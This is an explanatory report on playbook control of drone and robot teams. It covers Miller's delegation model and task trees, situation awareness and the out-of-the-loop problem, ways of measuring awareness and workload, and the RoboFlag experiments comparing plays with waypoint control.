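# Playbook Control of Human-Machine Teams: How It Works, What It Does to Situation Awareness, and Where It Might Transfer

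## Playbook control, situation awareness and the out-of-the-loop problem

Playbook control is a method for directing automated vehicles or software by calling a named "play". A play is a template that fixes some of the steps toward a goal and leaves others to the operator or the automation. Engineers developed the method largely for uncrewed aircraft, ground robots and boats (many sources say "unmanned"), so that one person could command several of them without steering each one.

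In *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018) simulated a road-watching task in which two operators shared a pool of three or five drones. Without plays, an operator placed waypoints on a map for each drone, then panned, tilted and zoomed each camera with a hand controller. With plays, the operator could call "Route Recon" for the road and either pick the drones or let the software pick from those already under that operator's control. The software then computed a flight path from the current positions of the drones and the road, flew the drones along it and swept their cameras over the route. The operator still had to interpret the pictures, tell civilian vehicles from military ones and decide what to do about them.

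A second play in the same simulator, "Prosecute Target", divided the work between software and operator differently. The software locked the cameras onto a target and put a laser and a weapon on standby, but the operator had to switch on the laser and fire the weapon.

The idea of playbook control comes from team sports. In *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*, Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002) compared the operator to a quarterback, who calls a play that the whole team already knows instead of commanding each player's every movement. They were working on a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, whose goal was for one person to control five or more combat drones in a realistic simulation. They wrote that each drone then flying over Afghanistan reportedly needed four to five controllers. They proposed that the operator delegate,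 handing over a task together with limits on how the subordinate may do it. Delegating to a machine requires a shared task model, which is a hierarchy of tasks, subtasks and parameters that both the person and the machine can use to describe what is to be done.

### How much the operator has to specify

Calling "Route Recon" takes far less instruction than placing waypoints. Human factors researchers use the term "granularity of control" for how detailed the operator's instructions must be. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee's review of how people and AI systems work together, gives a four-step scale for it. The right-hand column below applies each step to the road.

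| Step | What the operator supplies | Watching the road |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Every movement, as it happens | Steers each drone and points each camera |
| Programmable control | Each task and its parameters | Enters a route and camera settings for each drone |
| Playbook control | The choice of a play, with adjustments if needed | Calls "Route Recon" for this road, and perhaps picks the drones |
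| Goal-based control | A high-level goal | Asks to know about all traffic on the road, by whatever means |

The scale runs from fine control at the top to coarse control at the bottom. The committee calls the coarse end "low granularity", although a reader might expect "low" to mean close to the machine. The committee quoted the scale from Mica Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), and the same four steps appear in her 2018 talk, *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*. The steps are one researcher's categories and aren't necessarily evenly spaced. Real interfaces can also fall between these steps. In the condition that Fern and colleagues called "Manual", operators set waypoints and the drones flew to them by themselves, so the flying part of the task was closer to programmable control than to joystick control. A study that reports an advantage for plays over "manual" control may therefore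 be comparing them with something already partly automated.

A play specifies both a goal and a set of approved methods for reaching it. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, illustrates this with the "Hail Mary" in American football, in which many players run far downfield and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. The players can run in many different patterns and still be playing a Hail Mary. If the quarterback keeps the ball and runs, the team may gain just as many yards, but it has not carried out the play that was called.

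The same distinction applies to a subordinate's obligations. In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller distinguishes giving a subordinate a goal from giving it a plan. A subordinate given a goal must reach it by any available means, while one given a plan must follow it whatever the outcome. Either must report if it cannot do so. Early playbook prototypes accepted plans and additional requirements ("stipulations") from the operator but not goals alone, although Miller thought a modest change to the task model would allow them.

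Operators can use the approved methods to predict what the machines will do. Someone who calls "Route Recon" knows that the drones will fly around the road with their cameras on it, and can treat a drone that heads elsewhere as a sign of trouble. Someone who asks only about the traffic has no such expectation, since the software might move a drone or rely on a roadside sensor. The operator still has to monitor the drones during a play, because it leaves some details unspecified. Miller points out that people fill the gaps in an instruction with shared background rules that machines mostly lack, and he accepts that mixing explicit instructions with unstated assumptions can produce unexpected behaviour in any moderately complex system.

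### What the operator needs to know

Situation awareness is the usual name for the knowledge that this watching should produce. The National Academies committee used Endsley's definition from 1988, which has three levels:

- Level 1 is perceiving what matters in the surroundings. The operator sees that a truck has stopped and that one drone has turned away from the road.
- Level 2 is understanding what it means. The operator realises that the northern stretch, where the truck stands, now has no camera on it.
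- Level 3 is projecting what will happen next. The operator foresees that the truck will reach a junction before another drone can get there.

The three levels apply to the automation as much as to the road. An operator can understand the traffic very well and still not know why a drone has turned. Endsley lists the questions that people in this position ask: what is it doing, why did it do that, and what will it do next?

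The out-of-the-loop problem occurs when operators lack this knowledge. They are slower to notice that the automation needs correcting, and slower to understand the trouble once they do. The National Academies committee gave three causes. The first is poor monitoring, because people are bad at staying vigilant over a system that rarely fails, and worse when they trust it and have other work to do. The second is poor feedback from displays that omit or obscure what the automation is doing. The third is low engagement, because people process information more passively when they only watch than when they act.

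All three could arise on the road. An operator who has seen "Route Recon" work twenty times may stop checking it. The display may show the planned flight path but not the stretch that the cameras keep missing. And an operator who calls a play doesn't learn the shape of the road and the likely gaps in coverage, as they would by placing each waypoint by hand. Better software does not necessarily help. Endsley's "automation conundrum" holds that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it becomes, the less likely its operators are to know what they need to know and be able to take over. If so, this is a problem for playbook control, because designers would aim for plays that work nearly every time.

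### Who does what, and who decides when that changes

Granularity describes the instruction, while level of automation describes how much of a given task the automation does and how much authority it has over that task. The two are easy to confuse because they often change together, but they can vary independently. "Prosecute Target" needs only a brief instruction, yet the automation has no authority to fire. A programmed autopilot may need pages of settings and then fly for hours without requesting any input. The level also differs between tasks within a single play. In "Route Recon", the software does nearly all of the flying and none of the identification.

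Some researchers reject scales of automation level altogether. According to the committee, critics have called the scales unscientific and said they fix the division of work in advance, as if people and machines were interchangeable. Endsley and David Kaber replied that levels can change from moment to moment, and that without them nobody could define "semi-autonomous" precisely or study its effects systematically. Their reply seems sound for the purposes of this report, as long as "level" refers to a named task and not to a whole vehicle or mission.

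In adaptive automation, the system changes the level of automation. It may do so at a set time or in response to a critical event, a drop in the operator's performance or a physiological signal. For example, the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes over the controls of a fighter aircraft when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. In adaptable automation, the human operator changes the level. Playbook control is mainly adaptable, because the operator decides when to call a play, how much of it to specify and when to go back to moving waypoints by hand.

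The case for adaptable automation is that people can prepare for a change they make themselves. But the operator may be too busy to make the change when it would help most, and managing the automation is itself work. For example, a pilot about to hit a mountain cannot be relied on to call a "Pull Up" play. This is presumably why Miller and others suggested in 2005 that some systems should mix adaptable and adaptive automation.

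The operator also has to recognise a non-optimal play environment, in which either no play exists for the situation or the available plays suit it poorly. Suppose the truck leaves the road and drives across a field. "Route Recon" may keep every drone on its path, as designed, and raise no alarm while the operator loses the truck. The automation has not failed in any ordinary sense, so only a person who understands both the situation and the play's limits will know to do something else.

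### How researchers measure awareness and workload

Researchers cannot observe situation awareness directly, so their conclusions about whether playbook control keeps operators in the loop depend partly on how they measure it. The committee pointed to a well-developed body of work on objective measures. These methods measure different things, so a result from one cannot substitute for a result from another.

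The best-known objective measure of situation awareness is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes the simulation at unpredictable moments, blanks the screens and asks the operator questions such as which drones are over the road, which one has the least fuel and where the truck will be in a minute. The experimenter then checks the answers against the simulator's record. Good questions can cover all three levels of situation awareness. But because the screens are blank, SAGAT partly tests memory, and an operator who sensibly looks up fuel figures when needed instead of memorizing them will score badly. It can also miss brief lapses between freezes, and it can't be used in real flight because the aircraft can't be paused.

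Researchers can instead ask questions while the task is running, with the displays still visible, and record how quickly and accurately the operator answers. Operators who know where to find information can then score well, and the method also works outside a simulator. However, a question about fuel prompts the operator to check the fuel gauge, so asking can create the awareness it was meant to measure. The questions also add to the operator's workload. A slow answer may mean that the operator has lost track of the drones or is busy saving one.

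Self-ratings are cheaper. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks operators to rate the demand that the situation makes on their attention, the supply of attention they have for it, and their understanding of it. The usual score is:

Situation awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

People cannot report what they do not know they have missed, so a confident operator with a wrong picture of the situation may score well on SART. The formula also poses a particular problem for playbook research. An operator who rates understanding at 4, demand at 6 and supply at 5 scores 3. If a play cuts demand to 3 and changes nothing else, the score doubles to 6, although the operator understands the situation no better. A higher SART score under playbook control could therefore reflect only a reduction in workload.

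The remaining method is to infer situation awareness from performance. If an operator spots a failed camera in five seconds and sends another drone, the operator probably knew what was going on. Performance measures are close to what designers care about, but they are weak evidence of awareness. Good automation can keep the mission score high while the operator knows very little, and an operator who understands the situation perfectly can still make a poor decision or press the wrong button. A better test is to make the automation fail, or to give the operator a situation that the plays do not fit, and time the recovery. Even this test is limited, because participants who have seen one staged failure will be looking out for the next.

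Workload, the mental demand on the operator, needs its own measure. Many studies use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), on which participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Fern and colleagues collected these ratings after every trial. A low rating is a good result only if the operator is still following events, because someone who has stopped paying attention to the drones may also find the job easy.

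### The two gaps named in 2022

The National Academies committee thought that playbook control showed promise for military use and could reduce the work of instructing automation. The first of two research gaps it named was the effect of playbook control on situation awareness and out-of-the-loop performance. The committee suspected that queuing up more tasks might leave operators less aware.

Miller and colleagues, who developed the method, had expected the opposite. In 2002 they listed better situation awareness among the benefits of delegation, because the operator stays actively engaged in creating, reviewing and monitoring the plan. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because they seem to be about different operators. One builds a plan with the software and inspects the result, while the other calls a play and turns to something else. Miller notes that calling a play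 is very fast, while reviewing or negotiating the plan takes longer but gives the supervisor a better understanding of what the subordinate will do. If he is right, operators learn the least when they use a play in the way that saves the most effort, so researchers testing playbook control need to report which way their participants used it.

The second gap was whether playbook control would suit new applications in multi-domain operations, which combine military actions across land, sea, air, space, cyberspace, information and the electromagnetic spectrum. The committee proposed studying playbooks for training, debriefing and communication as well as for control. It also observed that developers had not yet combined plays with more advanced AI, particularly deep learning. An operator can picture in advance what a drone will do when it flies around a road, but it is much less clear what the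 equivalent would be for a learned system working on a computer network.

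## A mission planner for uncrewed combat aircraft: how a play is defined and called

An operator can predict what a drone will do after a two-word command only if the operator and the software interpret the command the same way. Miller and colleagues built a shared set of meanings into a prototype planner for teams of uncrewed combat aircraft, described in 2002. A mission leader would use the planner on the ground before take-off. It grew out of earlier Honeywell simulations of several uncrewed F-16 fighters and offered only three top-level plays: Interdiction (attacking enemy forces and supplies before they reach the fighting), Airfield Denial (stopping the enemy from using an airfield) and Suppress Enemy Air Defenses.

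### What the designers took from human delegation

Miller and colleagues identified the conditions under which commanders and managers successfully delegate work to people they cannot watch, and treated those conditions as requirements for software. The subordinate must know the job. The supervisor must know the subordinate's limits, and either stay within them or give more detailed instructions when in doubt. The two must share a language for talking directly about tasks, goals and constraints, and it must work both in a hurry and at leisure. The instruction must also define what the subordinate may decide alone. Leaving more decisions to the subordinate saves the supervisor more work, and the supervisor can choose how much to leave each time.

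A sports playbook meets these conditions because the players learn the plays in advance. It also works at different speeds. A basketball captain can call a play by name during the game, and the team can discuss it during a time-out or develop new plays between games. The 2002 prototype belonged at the slow end of this range. Its designers expected the same approach to work for a pilot in flight, who might tell an uncrewed wingman to "Reconnoiter" an area and let it choose its path and speed. *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots* (2016) later described playbooks as one of two main approaches then emerging for one person commanding a squad of robots. It also noted that an operator could start with a play and then re-task a single robot when necessary.

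### The parts of the system

Five components stand between the operator's click and the movement of an aircraft:

- The playbook interface is the screen on which the operator chooses tasks and sets their details.
- The shared task model stores the tasks that the operator and the planner work with.
- The planner, which the paper names the Mission Analysis Component, checks the operator's instructions and fills in what they leave out. It can draw on specialised tools such as a route planner.
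- The event handler takes the finished plan and adjusts it from moment to moment during the flight.
- The control algorithms turn the adjusted instructions into movements of the aircraft and actions of its sensors.

The event handler and the control algorithms are not strictly part of the delegation system, but they affect what the operator needs to understand. An aircraft may depart from the approved plan because the event handler has responded to something in flight, and the operator must be able to distinguish this from a fault.

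### The task model, and how much one call leaves open

A conventional task analysis in human factors describes what the person does. The shared task model describes what the aircraft can do, since those are the tasks that the operator will command. Miller and colleagues illustrated it with a small hypothetical tree, separate from the three plays in the prototype. The top task, "Perform Mission", branches into Combat Air Patrol, Air Attack and Ground Attack, and a mission generally uses only one of them. Ground Attack then breaks down as follows:

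- Ingress, the flight in: take off, assemble (optional), fly to the objective
- Defence suppression (optional): by artillery support, by a decoy or by an auxiliary attack
- Target attack
- Egress, the flight out

The tree fixes the play's content and some of the order of its steps. Take-off comes before everything else, and if the aircraft assemble, they do so before flying to the objective. An operator who calls "Ground Attack" authorises any combination of steps that fits the tree and excludes all others.

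The paper does not count these combinations, but a simple count illustrates how much the call leaves open. The aircraft either assemble or do not, which gives two options. Defence suppression may be absent, or it may take any one of its three forms, which gives four. If the two choices are independent, the call permits 2 × 4 = 8 structurally different missions. Further instructions reduce the number:

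| What the operator specifies | Variants left |
|---|---|
| "Ground Attack" | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| "Ground Attack", with defence suppression by any method | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| "Ground Attack", with defence suppression by decoy | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| "Ground Attack", with defence suppression by decoy, and assemble first | 1 × 1 = 1 |

Naming the suppression method removes six of the eight possibilities. Specifying whether to assemble then takes about as much effort but removes only one more. An operator who is short of time would therefore gain the most predictability by settling the branches with the most alternatives. The number of alternatives is only a rough guide, though, because a commander may care far more about whether one of the aircraft flies as a decoy than about whether they assemble.

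The count also understates how much remains open, because it covers only the structure of the mission. Route, speed, altitude and timing can all vary, so even the last row of the table describes many possible flights. Miller and colleagues accepted that the operator would have less fine control in exchange for plays that are quick to call by name.

### From a general model to an executable plan

Before planning starts, the tree contains only general knowledge. Miller and colleagues call the tree at this stage the General Task Model and compare it with what a trained pilot knows on the way into a briefing. The pilot knows what tasks a ground attack can include, their order, the equipment they use and roughly how long they take, but knows nothing about today's mission.

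The operator turns the general model into a plan for one mission by selecting tasks where the tree branches and setting parameters, such as the location of the objective. Tasks generally have a start time and either an end time or a duration. These timing parameters are awkward to set because, for many low-level tasks, nobody can say in advance when the aircraft will need them.

The paper gives names to the stages of this process. The table puts them in plainer words.

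| State of the model | What is settled | The equivalent among human pilots |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing about this mission | What pilots know from training |
| Partly specified | Some tasks and some parameters | The commander announces a ground attack but leaves defence suppression to the pilots |
| Executable | Enough for the software to do the rest | The pilots have what they need to fly |
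| Fully specified | Every task and parameter, down to the lowest level | The record of a mission already flown |

Even an executable plan is only partly specified, and how much detail it needs depends on the software. Some route planners cannot start without waypoints, while a more capable planner could begin from a task near the top of the tree. The designers often made the operator supply items that the software might have been able to choose, such as the target, presumably for reasons of responsibility rather than because of a technical limit.

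A full specification makes sense only in hindsight, because it would include instructions such as setting the flaps to 3.17 degrees at 13:42:27.16. The need for a particular flap setting becomes clear only fractions of a second beforehand, so if a commander wrote such a plan the day before, it would be out of date before takeoff.

Flaps also show why the designers needed two stopping points in the tree. "Human primitive tasks" are the lowest-level tasks an operator can or would want to command. "Automation primitive tasks" are the lowest-level tasks the automation must reason about to produce the behaviour. An operator may need to command a particular speed or attitude in one application, but only a position in another. In both cases, the automation has to work out the flaps, trim tabs and fuel flow. The planner can stop earlier if the event handler can take over from there.

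The human level is usually the higher of the two, partly to keep the aircraft stable. Between the two levels, the automation therefore makes choices that the operator cannot command and may not see. This affects situation awareness, though the paper does not pursue the point. If a flap sticks, the operator can respond only with coarser commands, such as sending the aircraft home.

### How the planner checks and completes a plan

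The Mission Analysis Component is a hierarchical task network planner. It breaks a broad task into smaller ones using one of the methods listed for that task, then breaks those down in turn until it reaches tasks that the event handler can accept. The prototype combined this with constraint propagation, which works out how each choice limits the remaining choices.

If the operator picks a distant target, the aircraft will burn more fuel on the way, and perhaps none will have enough left for an auxiliary attack on the air defences. The planner can then remove that option from the menu. This would cut the Ground Attack variants from eight to six (2 × 3), although the operator has said nothing about defences.

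While the operator builds the plan, the planner keeps checking its feasibility, which Miller and colleagues define as the plan's ability to achieve the top-level task within the available resources. It can grey out options that earlier decisions have made impossible and report which constraints a plan breaks. It can also complete the plan from wherever the operator stops, choosing among the feasible alternatives by how they use resources. The completed plan must include everything the operator specified. If no such plan exists, the planner reports why, and the operator can withdraw a choice and try again.

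Continual checking keeps operators from building on a choice that cannot work. It also encourages them to state the critical details first, since the planner then fits everything else around those details.

But a feasible plan is not necessarily a good one. The paper's diagram of the system labels the planner's output "provably correct plans", but the proof is only as good as the constraints in the model. A plan may satisfy all of them and still attack the wrong target. A play can also be feasible but suit the situation badly, a problem that later drone experiments examined. In *Trust and Delegation*, Miller wanted the checks to cover more of the background rules that people leave unstated. For example, the software should warn the supervising pilot before starting a play that would run an aircraft down to the minimum fuel it needs to get home.

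### Calling "Airfield Denial"

The prototype's screen had the plan in its upper half. Below it were a list of available aircraft, a space for the aircraft in use and a map. An operator planning an Airfield Denial mission would go through these steps:

1. The operator clicks "Airfield Denial". A menu offers to hand the whole task to the planner or to let the operator develop it further. It also lists the optional subtasks that are currently feasible. The task model already contains the usual phases, which are ingress, attack and egress, and allows the suppression of air defences before or during the attack.
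2. The operator supplies four required items: a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. Selecting an item from the menu activates the map, and the operator then clicks on a location. Because the operator has already selected the item, the software can record the click as, say, the rendezvous point and not just as a pair of coordinates.
3. The operator may choose particular aircraft by moving them into the space for aircraft in use, or may leave the choice to the planner.
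4. The operator may add detail to any phase. Selecting ingress brings up a blank template, not a default plan. The operator can then choose whether the aircraft fly in formation or dispersed, limit their altitude on take-off or specify waypoints.
5. The operator clicks "Finish Plan". The planner completes the plan or explains the obstacle, such as a target beyond the range of the aircraft's fuel. The operator can review the result and open a timeline that shows what each aircraft will be doing.

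An operator who leaves the choice of aircraft and the details of each phase to the planner has very little to do. Miller and colleagues report that a viable plan could take as few as five selections. They do not list the five, but one play and four map points would account for them. They also give no count for planning the same mission by hand, so the figure does not show how much work calling a play saves.

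The prototype also did not yet let operators create new top-level plays, so a mission that fell outside the three had no play. In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller describes further problems in moving the system from planning to live control. If an operator calls "Airfield Denial" for an aircraft that is already circling, the software needs to drop the take-off step or mark it as done. A live system would also have to keep checking the plan during the flight and report when headwinds, equipment failures or enemy action made success unlikely.

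### Five forms of delegation

The Airfield Denial call combines two kinds of instruction. The play is a plan, although a very general one, and the four map points are requirements that any detailed version of the plan must meet. In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller lists five kinds of instruction that a supervisor can give, separately or in combination:

| Form | Example | What the subordinate must do | Where Miller had implemented it |
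|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Destroy this airfield | Achieve it by any available means | Not yet |
| Full or partial plan | Fly an Airfield Denial mission | Follow the plan, whatever the outcome | Playbook prototypes |
| Negative constraint | Do not fly through this valley | Avoid the action or state | Not yet |
| Positive constraint, or "stipulation" | Use this staging point | Include the action or state | Playbook prototypes |
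| Priorities, or "policy" | Reconnaissance traffic matters more than routine weather data | Seek the outcome with the highest value | A separate system for communications |

For the first four, a subordinate who cannot comply must report it.

Negative constraints, which prohibit a task or a resource, would have been fairly easy to add. The 2002 paper had already listed them among its requirements for the interface, and Miller thought they might need only a new control on the screen and a planner that applied them. They suit an operator who fears one particular outcome and has no preference among the rest. In the Ground Attack tree, forbidding decoys would rule out their use but leave six of the eight variants open, so the mission would not become much more predictable.

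Setting a priority means saying how important something is, without naming anything for the subordinate to do. In Miller's example, a system allocated battlefield communications bandwidth according to the importance a commander gave each type of request. A request for weather information might score 0.2, but one made as part of a reconnaissance task, to send weather information from a particular satellite to a particular division, might score 0.8. Where these rules overlapped, the commander ordered them, typically with the most specific first, and the software applied the first one that matched.

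More senior commanders could have rules of their own. In Miller's worked example, a junior commander's rule gives a request 0.9, but the next commander's value of 0.5 replaces it. The most senior commander's rule assigns 0.7, and the system averages this with the 0.5 from below:

(0.5 + 0.7) ÷ 2 = 0.6

A policy can cover situations that nobody anticipated, and *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots* suggests that policies may be a more natural way for one person to manage several robots. They seem less helpful for prediction, because whether a request with a score of 0.6 gets through depends on what else is competing for the network at the time. Miller had not yet combined policies and plays in one system, though he thought how to do so was clear. A commander who names one mission as the most important has already implied that it should come first for aircraft, fuel and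 bandwidth.

The five forms describe what the supervisor asks for, but not how far the automation may go without checking back. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, acknowledged that playbook systems had largely kept this authority constant. The software could make any plan within the operator's constraints, and it submitted the plan for approval before or while carrying it out. The timing matters because an operator who first sees the plan when the aircraft are already flying it has to notice a problem and interrupt, which people out of the loop do badly.

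Miller proposed making the automation's authority adjustable. With full authority, it would simply act. With less, it might have to report its actions, let the supervisor override them, or wait for approval before acting. With less still, it could only recommend a plan or comment on one that the supervisor was making. The supervisor could set the authority separately for each subtask, so that a drone might fly to a target on its own but only recommend how to photograph it. Resources could also have their own settings, so that the software might use a company's own drone freely but need permission to use the battalion's. Standing rules could also limit the automation's authority, for example by requiring human approval for every release of weapons.

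### The case for delegation, and what the designers had measured

Miller and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman made the general case for this approach in a 2007 article in *Human Factors*. They were responding partly to the problems of "static" automation, in which designers fix the division of work in advance. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) lists over-reliance, loss of skill and reduced situation awareness among these problems. Adaptive automation might avoid them, but Charles Billings and David Woods had objected in 1994 that it could make a system less predictable.

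Miller and Parasuraman proposed adaptable automation, modelled on how a human supervisor decides how much to delegate. They treated a level of automation as a pattern of roles and permissions across many tasks, rather than one setting for a whole machine. They therefore argued that delegation requires a shared hierarchical task model. Without one, a supervisor could not delegate flying to the target while keeping control of the attack.

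Their argument only partly answers the objection about unpredictability. The operator knows when the division of work has changed, but may still not know which of the eight versions of Ground Attack the planner will choose. To know that, the operator has to give more detail or read the finished plan.

In 2002 Miller and colleagues predicted that delegation would improve situation awareness, decisions about when to use the automation, user acceptance, overall performance, and physical and mental health, and that it would make workload more balanced. They measured none of these benefits. They wrote that the literature gave "every reason to believe" in them, but that they did not yet have a simulation rich enough to test them. In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller still described the work as a proof of concept, without rigorous evaluations involving human operators.

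The prediction about situation awareness has a plausible mechanism. In *Trust and Delegation*, Miller gives the example of an anaesthetist who reviews several subordinates' initial plans and hears periodic updates, but lets significant deviations interrupt other work. A called play could serve the same purpose as those plans. However, the operator would need a display that compares the aircraft's behaviour with the play. The 2002 paper discusses such a display as a requirement for most applications but does not present it as tested.

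Other research suggested caution about the "Finish Plan" button. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe an experiment by Ericka Rovira and colleagues in which participants matched friendly units with enemy targets in a simulated battle. Some had an aid that only supplied information, such as the distances between units. Others had an aid that ranked all the options, offered the top three or gave a single best choice. When the advice was correct, the aids improved accuracy, and the single best choice helped most. When it was wrong, accuracy fell drastically with all three kinds of recommendation, but not with information alone. The drop was larger with an aid that was right 80 per cent of the time than with one that was right 60 per cent of the time, probably because participants had less reason to doubt the more reliable aid.

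The playbook planner also recommends an answer, so operators might accept a poor plan in the same way. But a playbook operator first sets constraints that the answer must meet, which may prevent some errors and may make others easier to notice. Experiments are needed to show whether it does. Miller warned that delegating to a poorly trained or mismatched subordinate can cause more work than it saves. By the time he published that warning, he and Parasuraman had begun testing playbook-like interfaces with people in RoboFlag, a game in which one person directs a team of simulated robots.

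## RoboFlag: one person directing up to eight simulated robots

RoboFlag is a computer game of capture the flag in which a person directs one team of simulated robots against another. Researchers at Cornell University developed it to study how people control groups of vehicles. It gave Parasuraman, Miller and their colleagues participants whose performance they could measure and an opponent that kept acting while those participants planned, both of which the 2002 mission planner had lacked.

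*Enhancing RoboFlag Users' Situational Awareness* (Shankar, Jin and colleagues, 2004) describes the second version of the game. Each team's robots start in a home zone and have to protect a defence zone that contains their flag. A robot can travel 30 metres before it must go home to refuel. The screen shows each robot's field of view as a cone and lists the robots' status along the bottom.

The operator can give commands at three levels:

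- A waypoint is a destination on the field. The robot travels there and does nothing else.
- A play is a pre-programmed behaviour. With "patrol border", a robot guards the line between the two halves of the field and reacts to attackers. Other plays send robots to capture the flag or to chase the nearest opponent.
- A superplay combines several plays and needs more than one robot. The choices are offence, defence and a mixture of the two.

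Even at the waypoint level, the robots drive themselves, so "manual" control in these experiments is partly automated, as it was in the road-watching study by Fern and colleagues.

The game uses very few of the planner's features. The operator selects some robots and presses a button, without filling in a task tree or reviewing a finished plan. RoboFlag therefore tests the quick way of using plays, where, according to Miller, the operator learns least about what the subordinates will do.

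### Three experiments with equal teams

*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments in which participants supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents.

The first experiment varied the opponent's "posture", meaning whether it mainly attacked or mainly defended. When the posture was unpredictable, the delegation interface raised the mission success rate and shortened the missions. Quick commands should help most in this situation, because an operator who discovers that the other side is attacking has to give several robots new jobs at once, and one play can replace a string of waypoints.

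In the second experiment, participants performed best when they could use both plays and waypoints. Their self-rated workload also rose slightly, although the designers of playbook control had hoped to reduce the operator's work. The extra effort may have come from having to decide which kind of command to use.

The third experiment compared eight interfaces that differed in the level of command available and in how many robots a single command could cover. The table below rearranges the combinations that Furukawa, one of the experiment's researchers, laid out in *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface*.

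| Commands available | One robot at a time | All robots together | Any number of robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints only | Restricted | Restricted | Flexible |
| Plays only | Restricted | Not tested | Flexible |
| Superplays only | Not tested | Restricted | Flexible |
| All three | Not tested | Not tested | Flexible |

Participants did better with the flexible interfaces when they had four robots. With eight robots, the advantage disappeared.

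Three of the four flexible interfaces offered only one kind of command, and were flexible in that the operator could choose how many robots received it. Only the interface in the bottom row let the operator switch between waypoints, plays and superplays. The result for four robots is therefore partly about grouping robots, and it is weaker evidence than the second experiment for mixing plays with manual control.

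### Why the advantage disappeared with eight robots

Participants reported more workload with eight robots than with four, and more with the three waypoint-only interfaces than with the interfaces that offered plays. The researchers suspected that full flexibility became a burden in the larger game because the operator had to keep choosing a level of command and a group of robots while the opponent moved.

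Furukawa examined this idea with a computer model of the operator. He divided the work into recognising the situation, deciding what to do and giving the command. The model gave each step a randomly varying duration and a load on the operator's vision, hearing, thinking, movement and speech, then added up the load over 60 simulated seconds. Furukawa ran it 1,000 times for each combination of interface and team size.

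Two of his assumptions matter most. The first was how often the operator would have to step in and correct the robots. For operators who could command any number of robots, he set these probabilities:

| Command | Four robots | Eight robots |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Plays | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Superplays | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The second assumption was that decisions take longer when there are more options to choose from.

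As in the participants' ratings, the model produced higher workload with eight robots than with four, and high workload for the fully flexible interface, especially with eight. But Furukawa had built much of this into the model by doubling the need to step in for eight robots and making decisions take longer with the interface that had the most options. The similarity shows that his explanation is consistent with the ratings, but not that workload removed the advantage, because the model estimates only workload, not who captures the flag.

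The model also underestimated workload when one command went to every robot. Furukawa had assumed that operators would step in less often in those conditions. The fit improved when he used the higher probabilities from the table, and he suggested that the need to step in may not depend on how many robots a command covers. That is reasonable, but he judged the correction using the same ratings that had prompted it.

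The opponent's team grew along with the participant's, so participants directing eight robots had more machines to supervise and more opponents to watch. To separate these effects, researchers had to change the size of one team while holding the other constant.

### Plays alone were slower than waypoints alone

In *Human Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (2006), Squire, Trafton and Parasuraman had twelve participants direct teams of four, six or eight robots against a team of six. The participants used five interfaces, including one with only plays, one with only waypoints and one that let them choose freely between the two.

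Participants who had only plays took longer to finish a mission than participants who had only waypoints. The gain from a free choice between the two fell just short of statistical significance. With only twelve participants, the study could have missed a real benefit of moderate size, but it gives less support to mixed control than the second of the 2005 experiments did.

These results count against the simple claim that plays make operators faster. In this game, the pre-programmed behaviours performed worse than a person moving the robots by hand, so any benefit from playbook control would have come from operators being able to stop using the plays.

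### The cost of changing strategy

Being able to leave a play is useful only if the operator can do so quickly. In *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload* (2007), Freedy, Weltman and colleagues, including Parasuraman, named long switching times and increased or uneven workload as possible drawbacks of delegation interfaces. They regarded the RoboFlag results as a partial validation on a relatively simple task and called for tests in tactically realistic scenarios.

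A switch cost is the extra time people need when they change to a different task instead of repeating the last one. Squire and Parasuraman measured these costs in *Effects of automation and task load on task switching during human supervision* (2010).

Participants supervised four or eight robots in a game of capture the flag. They took longer to switch between tasks at a high level of automation than at a low one, but the number of robots did not affect switching time. This complicates the idea that workload explains why the advantage disappeared with eight robots. If switching contributed, operators must have switched more often, since each switch took about as long with eight robots as with four.

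More automation might slow a switch for at least three reasons. The first is the out-of-the-loop problem. A person who has been running plays may have to work out where the robots are and why before giving a different command, while one who has been placing waypoints already knows.

The second is the screen layout. Shankar and colleagues criticised the original RoboFlag layout because its play buttons were in no particular order, so operators had to search through them during a fast game. If the switching experiment used a similar layout, operators may have spent some of the delay looking for a button.

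The third is that participants in the 2010 study chose when to switch. They may have switched mostly at difficult moments, when any command would have taken longer. An experimenter could check this by telling participants to switch at randomly chosen times and comparing the delays.

None of these measurements shows how long an operator takes to recover from a failure. Switching experiments time a change that the operator has decided to make, while the out-of-the-loop problem also includes the time before the operator notices that anything is wrong. An operator could have a low switch cost and still lose a robot by failing to look at it.

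### Do operators rescue brittle plays?

The researchers attributed the weakness of play-only control to brittle automation, meaning that plays work in the situations their programmers anticipated and fail in others. For example, a robot running "patrol border" might keep to its line while an opponent slips past at the far end. An operator with waypoints can send the robot after the intruder, but an operator with only plays has to find another play that happens to produce the right movement. On this account, flexible interfaces do better because operators override plays that have stopped working.

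Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Play-only control was slower than waypoint-only control, as expected if operators were stuck with unsuitable behaviours. In the first experiment, delegation helped against an unpredictable opponent, the kind most likely to make a brittle play fail.

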